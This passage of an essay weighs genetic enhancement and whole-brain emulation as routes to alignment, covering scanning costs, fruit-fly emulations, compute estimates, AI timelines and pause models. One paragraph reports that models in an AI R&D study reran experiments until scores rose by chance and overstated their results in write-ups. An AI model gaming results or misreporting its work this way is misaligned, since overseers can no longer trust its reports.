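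The map of the human brain is even less complete. Google Research and Harvard released a scan of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2021, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Current American projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2 or 3 per cent of the whole brain.

### From a mouse to a person

A human brain has 86 billion neurons in about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, a volume about 2,400 times that of a mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). At 10 nanometres per voxel, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. The time that one electron microscope would need for a human brain is therefore

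(1.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ voxels) ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds

or about 190,000 years of continuous work. Spreading the work over 190,000 microscopes would bring it down to one year.

djbinder reaches the same figure by scaling up from a mouse, but writes that 20 microscopes "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has done this, and djbinder notes elsewhere in the memo that no mouse connectome exists. The four years is a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues. Wellcome's estimate, as Schons reports it, was similar, with 20 microscopes running for about five years.

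The estimate of 190,000 microscope-years is probably low for current equipment, because it assumes the highest average speed. Wellcome's estimate would give 240,000. Zanichelli and colleagues also extrapolate from a current project that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. At that rate, a human brain would need 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years. Larger voxels would reduce all these numbers, at the risk of losing the thinnest fibres.

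The cost is just as uncertain. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging budget for a mouse brain by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion, though microscopes would presumably get cheaper if someone ordered tens of thousands of them.

Expansion microscopy would be slower than this today. At LICONN's speed, scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. djbinder reduces that to 16,000 by assuming that LICONN's tissue preparation could work with ExA-SPIM, which images 56 times as many voxels a second. At $250,000 each, 16,000 such microscopes would cost $4 billion and could finish the scan in a year.

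No existing microscope combines that speed with the necessary resolution. ExA-SPIM resolves about 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth when the tissue is expanded four-fold. With 16-fold expansion, the same optics would resolve roughly 60 by 190 nanometres, still three or four times too coarse. Its developers are working on a better lens that may close the gap, but 16,000 is an engineering target, not a measured rate. Schons extrapolates from the cost of a mouse connectome and expects the first human one to cost about $100 billion, 25 times djbinder's figure for the microscopes.

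### What AI can speed up

PATHFINDER's improvement would not be enough for a human brain. In the human cortex sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction would leave nearly 4 billion hours, or about 1.9 million person-years. Software therefore needs to trace human brains with almost no human checking. Schons says many experts think they are on course to solve proofreading soon, which seems reasonable given how quickly the software has improved.

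Better software would also ease the storage problem. At one byte per voxel, the raw images would take up about 1.2 billion terabytes. djbinder estimates that 100 bits are enough to describe each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, so the finished map would take up only about 2,000 terabytes. If software could trace neurons as fast as microscopes imaged them, laboratories could delete most of the images as they went.

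Even with advanced AI, scanning a brain would still require fixing, cutting, swelling, staining and imaging the tissue. Robots could replace many of the 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers that djbinder thinks a one-year scan would need. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, and finishing it in a month instead of a year would take 12 times as many. But the chemical preparation would still take several weeks, because the fixatives and dyes soak in slowly and the gel needs time to set.

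A superintelligence might invent a better method. One candidate is X-ray imaging, which has resolved details under 40 nanometres without slicing the tissue, but only in tiny samples of dead brain. djbinder doubts that any method could scan a living brain without destroying it, since it would have to get petabytes of information out through tissue that blocks or scatters most signals. This is a good reason for doubt but not a proof, and djbinder admits to not having looked hard for alternatives.

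Researchers would have to test any scanning method on whole mouse brains first, probably more than once. djbinder expects this to add at least several months, even if each round took only two months. Skipping the tests would be reckless, because nobody can rescan a brain that the first scan has destroyed.

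## Running a scanned brain as software

A scan of a brain is a still picture, however detailed it is. To make it run, someone has to add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most whole-brain models use a very simple one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage, and g is the input it has recently received. The constants τₘ and τₛ set how slowly the voltage and the input fade. The term v₀ − v is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. If enough input arrives before it leaks away, v reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. Its voltage then resets, and g changes by ±n × w in each neuron it connects to, where n is the number of synapses between the two and w is the strength of each.

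The wiring map supplies n. The sign is positive if the neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. This depends on which neurotransmitter the neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues applied these equations to 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same constants, including a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts, and fading times of 20 and 5 milliseconds. Every constant came from earlier research except w, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at once.

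To run the model, researchers make chosen sensory neurons fire and see which other neurons respond. Adding a body requires two more sets of rules, one to turn events in a virtual world into sensory signals and one to turn the brain's output into movement. A brain map doesn't contain these rules, so researchers have to write them by hand or train software to supply them.

### Worms

Scientists have had a map of the neural wiring of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a convincing digital worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the two best-known attempts. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, modelled the worm's muscles and the channels that carry current into its cells. Few of those channels had been measured, so the builders borrowed values from other species. The simulated neurons could move the body, but they received no sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm,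 published in 2024, added that feedback and produced a worm that zigzags realistically. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, still finds the behaviour of both worms limited and often inaccurate.

The worm is hard to model despite its small size. Most of its neurons probably don't fire in the all-or-nothing way that the equations above assume. They also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring.

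### What the fly's wiring can predict

The fly model worked better than this history suggests. When Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. They randomly shuffled the connection strengths 100 times, and the motor neuron responded strongly in only one of the shuffled versions.

They also tested the model against living flies, whose neurons they had engineered to respond to light. The model predicted that activating 11 of 106 types of neuron would make a fly lift its proboscis. Ten of those did, as did 4 of the 95 types that it predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, though guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent without this experiment. The best evidence for the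 model is a prediction that surprised them. Other researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding, and in living flies it did.

Many of the errors arose because every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a neuron usually has no effect. The model also leaves out hormones, hunger, slow-acting chemical signals and the electrical junctions that join some neurons directly.

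### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly in much more modest terms.

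The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, and Shiu now works at Eon. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed signals between this brain and an existing virtual body. Virtual dust activated touch neurons on the antennae, and virtual sugar activated taste neurons. The team read the activity of a few output neurons. Two steered, one set the walking speed, and others started grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determined how the legs moved. The brain model acted like a driver with a steering wheel and an accelerator, a comparison Eon makes.

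Eon lists many limits to its demonstration. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affected the body. The demonstration used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a real fly's brain. The simulated fly's vision was somewhat "decorative", because what it saw barely affected what it did. It had essentially no hunger or hormones and couldn't learn. Eon also says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

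Two weeks later, a team led by the biologist Bing Brunton made the same criticism with a vivid demonstration. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained software to translate between the two, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also have produced a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, calling Eon's fly "not a full blown copy". The controllers could already make the body walk, so the walking is no evidence for the brain model. The 2024 experiments on feeding and grooming, which didn't involve a body, are still better evidence.

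### Later flies

Some researchers rely more on training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller that learns to move by trial and error. This may be useful for robotics, but the training makes it hard to tell how much the original wiring contributes.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used no training. The map they used includes the nerve cord, so they could read the leg motor neurons directly. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas that held 32 sources of odour and reached, on average, 95 per cent of the sources. When the researchers rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18 per cent.

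This is weaker evidence that the wiring can navigate than it looks, because a hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and worked out which way to turn. The network supplied a single number, which set whether the fly approached the odour and how strongly. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and held that number constant. Flies with shuffled wiring then reached 22.9 sources, almost the same as the 23.5 that intact flies reached. With the rule switched off, intact flies did no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had found a similar effect and acknowledged that their experiment didn't show the wiring working out the turn.

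Muñoz Arias also ran two complete maps, one from a female fly and one from a male, to see what they could do without such help. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis to sugar and stiffened a leg when something pushed it. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But neither fly could hold itself up, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air. Only the male's network signalled a take-off when a dark disc loomed towards it, though part of that difference comes from gaps in the female's map.

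As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a fly in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Eon's schedule for the mouse looks very optimistic, since a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

### The missing learning rules

Nearly all these models have fixed connections, although the connections in a person's brain change constantly. The largest gap in the science of emulation is in understanding the rules for those changes.

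Scientists have known for decades how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds, and they have workable equations for how a synapse weakens or strengthens over the next few seconds. Over minutes and hours, synapses change in more lasting ways, which is how the brain forms memories. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. These slower changes depend on genes switching on and off, newly made proteins, hormones and sleep. Researchers have formulas for them that fit particular laboratory experiments, but they don't know whether the formulas hold for everyday brain activity.

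An emulation without these learning rules might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not remember a conversation or learn a new field. It would therefore be useless for long research projects such as solving alignment.

Slightly wrong learning rules could be worse than no learning rules. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, antidepressants alter emotional responses, and lack of sleep disrupts learning, though all three leave the brain's wiring largely unchanged. By contrast, people can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore start out as recognisably the same person and then change as if it were on a drug.

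Minnick and colleagues' fly is a small example of how this can happen. They added one realistic learning rule, which weakened certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. Before training, all 20 flies went to the odour, and afterwards none did. But flies punished without the odour also learned to avoid the odour, because the network around the rule was unrealistic, with two-thirds of the neurons that should respond to odours firing all the time. The learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers cut the strength of another class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

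To find the real rules, researchers would need many records of a neuron's initial state, the signals it received and how it had changed some hours later. But the imaging destroys the tissue, so each neuron gives only one snapshot. One solution is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve each one at a chosen moment. If each measurement cost $30 to $100, a million would cost up to $100 million and 100 million would cost $3 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows whether the job would take closer to a million measurements or 100 million. The neurons would also need one to three months to mature, and they might not behave in a dish as they would in a brain.

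Another solution is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. This gives a complete record but is extremely slow. In 2025, simulating ten seconds of one chemical process in a single synapse took about 2,400 hours of processor time. At that rate, simulating an hour would take about 860,000 hours.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend small-animal studies in which researchers would also switch neurons on and off. These studies are probably the best way to find out which details matter. If people differ mainly in their wiring, much of the expense might come only once, because later emulations could reuse the same learning rules, with some adjustment for each person's genes.

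### What an emulation would cost to run

The computing cost depends first on how much detail each neuron needs. Zanichelli and colleagues consider single-point neurons, like those in the fly models, and neurons divided into five compartments, which capture some of the processing in a neuron's branches. The five-compartment model updates 10,000 times a second. Each neuron needs about 3.45 million operations per second and each synapse about 80,000, so a human brain needs

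(86 × 10⁹ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (170 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second of the kind that brain models need, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips.

Moving the data would take far more chips, about 9 million if each synapse needs 16 bytes of memory and the program reads every synapse 10,000 times a second. Nearly all of that work would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would solve the traffic problem and cut the total arithmetic by a factor of perhaps 10 to 50.

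Storage then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold every synapse in fast memory, whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 million gigabytes, which would fill 34,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Learning roughly doubles the storage needed. Using less precise numbers would reduce it to about 3.5 million gigabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it further, to between 1 and 2 million. That range of storage requires roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 chips, a middle figure, would cost $40,000 an hour.

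| Assumption | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step, without learning | 9 million | $18 million |
| Update synapses only when signals arrive, with learning | about 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Also delete the weaker synapses | 10,000 to 25,000 | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Do only the brain's useful work, on Carlsmith's estimate | 15 | $30 |

The last row uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs. But Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to do the brain's tasks, and an emulation also has to preserve one person's memories and habits. If those still fill 2 million gigabytes, the emulation needs 25,000 chips to hold them, however little arithmetic it does.

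Someone might shrink the emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. The smaller network could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour well. But training it to capture how the person would change over several years might require running the full emulation for those years first. It would also share some of the weakness of the chatbot trained on a diary.

Better hardware is more likely to help. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer chips hold up to 288 gigabytes of memory, which would reduce the number needed from 20,000 to about 5,600, though each one costs more. Chips designed for brain-like signals might also help. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the whole fly brain model onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*.

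Karnofsky's hope that digital people might run thousands of times faster than humans looks infeasible on this kind of hardware. The chips simulate the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and have to exchange signals after each one. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. Updating the neurons takes about 11 of those, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds, which is less than the updates alone take. One to five times human speed is therefore a reasonable range for early emulations.

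Even that is well beyond anything running now. Schons describes the largest attempt so far, in which the mathematician Jianfeng Feng and his colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 chips. Simulating five minutes took about ten hours, which is about 120 times slower than a real brain. The estimate of $40,000 an hour assumes a much more efficient program, which nobody has tried at human scale.

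### Testing a copy of a person

Feng's team based their model partly on an MRI scan of his own brain and found a moderate correlation between its activity and his. This comparison is far too weak a test for a copy of a person, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no agreed standard for a better one. Schons suggests an "embodied" Turing test, in which a model passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a recording of the real animal, but every current model fails it.

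A Turing test would in one respect be too easy a test of a human emulation, because a chatbot might pass it. A good test would concentrate on what an imitator couldn't know. Before the scan, a volunteer could write down memories they had never told anyone and seal them. They could also take the same tests of judgement, taste and skill several times, to show how much their answers vary from week to week. The emulation should recall the sealed memories, and its answers should differ from the volunteer's by no more than the volunteer's own answers varied. A chatbot trained on the volunteer's writing and a copy of the emulation with shuffled connections should take the same tests. If either did as well as the emulation, the brain scan would have added nothing.

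Zanichelli and colleagues also want to test how models respond to controlled disturbances. The volunteer could take the tests after a sleepless night or a strong coffee, and the emulation could take them with the same condition simulated. This would check some of the slower chemistry that ordinary conversation might not reveal.

Learning is the hardest thing to test, because the scan destroys the original brain and nobody can see how that person would have changed. Researchers would have to start with animals. They could teach mice a maze, scan their brains, and check whether the emulated mice knew the way, then see whether the emulations learned a second maze as quickly as living mice do. For a human emulation, the best available comparison would be how much other people's memories and personalities change over the same period. A year of that test would cost about $350 million at human speed,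 or $70 million at five times human speed.

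## Which technology arrives first

Genetically enhanced children or human emulations could help people deal with advanced AI only if they arrived in time. AI models are improving month by month, but the other technologies need years of laboratory work, and enhanced children would also need time to grow up.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Length here means how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate this time for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success is

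p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length of task it completes half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year and would reach about 270 hours, or seven working weeks, in late 2027, and more than a year of full-time work in late 2028.

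AI does less well on the work that companies give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on that work is only about three hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on benchmarks that greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right about the gap, but OpenAI's agents are also improving quickly on real work. In March they completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started giving them easier work.

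Models are weaker still where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, where a year earlier models had been clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

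AI is also speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, so either they overestimate the benefit or something else, such as computing power, still limits progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this question.

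People who study these trends disagree about when they will lead to AGI or superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine reports that most people in his field think the extreme risks are a few years away. djbinder, whose memo on emulation appeared earlier in 2026, expected AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that a shortage of computing power, or the need for real-world experiments, could slow progress even if AI learns to do open-ended research. On this evidence, AGI within ten years looks more likely than not, but a much longer wait is possible.

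### Waiting for children, or for better brain surgery

A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen for its genetic score would turn 15 in 2042 and 20 in 2047. Genetic selection can't help before then, and it would add only a few IQ points.

Strong methods can't be used until laboratories can give an embryo the right chemical marks and have checked the results in animals. Monkey trials alone would take years, since a macaque needs about four years to mature. If this work takes between five and fifteen years, which is only a guess, and the first births follow a year later, the first strongly enhanced people would reach the ages of 15 to 20 between about 2047 and 2062. They would then have to learn enough about AI to contribute to alignment research, and there would be few of them at first.

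Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be faster overall. Geneticists can learn from the natural variation among billions of living people, but a researcher who tries a new treatment on an adult brain might wait a year for a single result. The volunteer might need months to learn to use any new ability, and would meanwhile get better at the tests through practice. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but they are a poor guide to whether it would make a person better at philosophy. Implants could also be slow to develop, since each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take several years of research, and his plan needs about three such increases.

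He also thinks reproductive methods have a larger market. Many parents would pay to protect their children from disease, and the same laboratory techniques would work for intelligence. He sees no comparable market for editing or rewiring healthy adult brains. He therefore guesses that adult methods are decades away unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he admits he could easily be wrong. An adult treatment that worked could help within a year or so of its discovery, which no genetic method can do.

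### When an emulation might run

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s. His budget for the human emulation depends on equipment getting cheaper, because he estimates that the first human connectome would cost $100 billion at current prices.

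The nearest milestones are more certain. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to map the whole brain by 2033. Schons thinks recent advances would allow a complete map in about five years for $100 million, whereas Wellcome estimated in 2023 that it would take up to 17 years.

The Allen Institute also puts human emulation a few decades away. This adds little independent support, because its article describes the report Schons led, which one of the institute's scientists co-wrote. Schons based his forecast for small animals on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts, so it reflects more than his own opinion. But people who work on emulation may be more hopeful than other neuroscientists.

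The human emulation he has in mind would also be generic, because builders would probably combine data from many brains. A copy of a particular person, with that person's memories and judgement, would take longer. Most plans that use emulations to solve alignment need that kind of copy.

AGI could bring human emulation much sooner by designing experiments, writing the simulation software and tracing the neurons in a scan. But djbinder argues that a human emulation would still take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year, because most of the steps have to happen in order. Laboratory neurons must mature before anyone can use them to study learning rules, those rules have to work reasonably well before a test on a mouse can reveal much, and the mouse test has to succeed before anyone scans a person. A careful team might also test on monkeys, and would need still more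 time to see whether an emulation stayed sane.

Six months looks too short for brain emulation, even for a superintelligence. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist, and the world now makes a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. djbinder thinks the microscopes are simple enough that mass-producing them would be a modest industrial project. Even so, factories and suppliers would need time to get started. More generally, Schons argues that emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical, so speeding up the digital ones doesn't speed up the whole project equally.

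| Route | Earliest substantial help | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | Now | Nothing, but people contribute less as the AI improves |
| Choosing among embryos | 2042 to 2047, with gains of a few IQ points | Growing up |
| Strong genetic methods | About 2047 to 2062 | Research, then growing up |
| Strong enhancement of adults | Decades, or less with enormous funding | Slow experiments on people |
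| Human emulation without AGI | Late 2040s to 2090s | Scanning, learning rules and money |
| Human emulation with AGI's help | Six months to over a year after AGI | Cell growth, testing and scanning |

### The reply to "AGI is too soon"

Benson-Tilsen has heard many times that his work will come too late. In a 2026 reply he agreed that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He also thinks an extra person or dollar goes further in his field than in others, since someone choosing a career might be the third person working to speed up intelligence amplification instead of the 3,000th working on AI safety.

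He expects a longer wait mainly because he doubts AI can produce good new ideas. He argues that models learned most of what they can do from human writing, much as a student can learn calculus without being able to invent it. They also need far more examples than people do to learn something new. Their rapid progress may therefore reflect how much human knowledge there was to copy. AI does help researchers write code, but he thinks the most important research is limited by a lack of ideas, so faster coding won't bring AGI much closer.

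A mathematical result from 2026 is strong evidence against this argument. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, so Claude had no existing proof to copy. Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the version written for a proof-checking program from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the proof may combine known methods in new ways, and that a human took part. But people also build new ideas from old ones, and if AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without true novelty, then a lack of novelty is no longer much of a guide to what AI will be unable to do.

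Results in AI research support him better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and asked it to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training, and seems to have relied on older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and their write-ups overstated how successful and original the results were.

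That is only one research problem, and newer models had probably seen the answer during training, so the same test can't show whether they are more inventive. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. But some who worked on the models' initial training had developed solutions jointly with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

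AI can evidently find new ideas when a computer can check whether they work, as a proof checker does. It is worse at deciding what is worth trying when nobody can check the answer quickly. Alignment research depends heavily on this judgement, so Benson-Tilsen has some reason to think humans will still be needed there. But AGI could still arrive soon, because humans can supply the missing ideas while AI does more and more of the other work.

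### What a small chance of more time is worth

Benson-Tilsen also argues that his work would be valuable even if AGI probably came first. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and extra effort brought that forward to year 40, the gain would be

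0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.052

The extra effort would therefore reduce the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points. The result depends very heavily on the yearly chance:

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI by | Chance of no AGI within 25 years | Gain from success in year 40 and not year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 28% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 7% | 1.0 point |
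| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.4% | 0.01 points |

Each row assumes that the yearly chance of AGI never changes. Someone who is unsure which row is right should average the gains, and the average can be substantial even for someone who expects AGI soon. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that today's methods lead to AGI, at 30 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent chance that AGI needs some missing insight, which lowers the rate to 3 per cent a year. The ten years saved are then worth about 1.6 points, almost all from the less likely case. This is the strongest part of Benson-Tilsen's reply, because it requires only that long waits remain possible.

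The calculation makes other favorable assumptions. It counts any AGI that arrives before the enhanced people as a disaster, and their arrival as a complete solution. If an early AGI had only an even chance of causing disaster, and enhanced people had a one-in-four chance of preventing it, the 5.2 points would fall to about 0.65. The calculation also assumes that extra effort could save ten years, and that the enhanced people wouldn't themselves bring AGI closer. If the other assumptions held, even 0.65 points would be a lot for a small field to achieve.

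### A pause that might collapse

Benson-Tilsen considers a pause a top priority and thinks people should use it to prepare for its end. In his view, making enhancement ready a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

djbinder's memo has a simple model of this for emulation. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months to build. The chance that the pause lasts long enough is e^(−hT). If researchers finish Δ months sooner, that chance rises by about

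V = hΔe^(−hT)

Speed is worth little if h is very small, because the pause will probably last anyway. It is also worth little if h is large, because the pause will probably collapse before either date. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the average pause lasts exactly as long as the project. Putting that into the formula gives a maximum of

V = Δ/(eT)

where e is about 2.718. This holds when Δ is small compared with T. djbinder guesses that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would save only 0.3 months afterwards, because a capable AI would redo most of the work. With T at 12 months, the most this could add to the chance of finishing in time is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percentage points.

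djbinder reduces this to 0.3 points because a real pause is unlikely to have exactly the ideal length. djbinder also guesses that the chance of both a pause and a real use for emulations is 1 per cent, and that finishing in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a benefit of about three in a million for $100 million. The two guesses affect the result far more than the formula does, and someone who thought a pause was ten times as likely would get ten times the benefit.

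Benson-Tilsen's calculation follows the same logic, with the arrival of AGI in place of the collapse of a pause. Finishing a 30-year genetic programme one year sooner could raise the chance of finishing in time by at most about 1.2 percentage points, while finishing a one-year emulation project a month sooner could raise it by up to 3.1. The shorter project has an even larger advantage if pauses tend to be brief. A pause that lasts two years on average has a 61 per cent chance of lasting at least one year, but only about one chance in three million of lasting 30.

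The one-year figure for emulation, however, applies only if AGI exists and can help with the science. If a pause began with today's AI, researchers would have better tools than Schons had when he made his forecast, but they might still need decades. A pause that began after AGI could be much shorter, but governments would have to stop anyone from misusing or improving a system that already existed. Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to come before AGI, so their plan needs at least 20 years for genetic enhancement, and probably more than 30 in total, including the enhanced researchers' work.

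### Is a pause in view?

Support for slowing AI development has grown among powerful people over the past year. After AI agents carried out several serious hacks in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express. Trump's opposition matters most because an enforced pause would need the US government. Amodei has since published a second essay on what AI legislation should include, as Zvi reports in *AI #197*, and OpenAI has suggested a way to track how fast models are improving. These proposals would help governments control the pace of AI development, but they fall far short of a decades-long halt.

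Companies can also hold back a model without slowing their research. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It says its own reports on this should not be read as a sign that it intends to pursue full self-improvement. It is also working to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

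The courts and diplomacy offer less immediate hope. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five American AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models. A victory would stop that work at those companies, but lawsuits are slow, and a Californian court can't bind developers in China. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI the same month. Zvi reports that "joint guardrails" are on the way, but Trump gave no details. A long pause probably requires an agreement between the two governments, so the talks are encouraging, but neither government has proposed stopping AI development.

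A slowdown of a year or two looks possible, but a halt of 20 years or more does not look likely on present evidence. The slowdown could be long enough to produce an emulation if it began once AI could do most of the scientific work. If it began now, it would end before a child from an embryo chosen today reached school age.

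## Whether emulated people would be safer than AI

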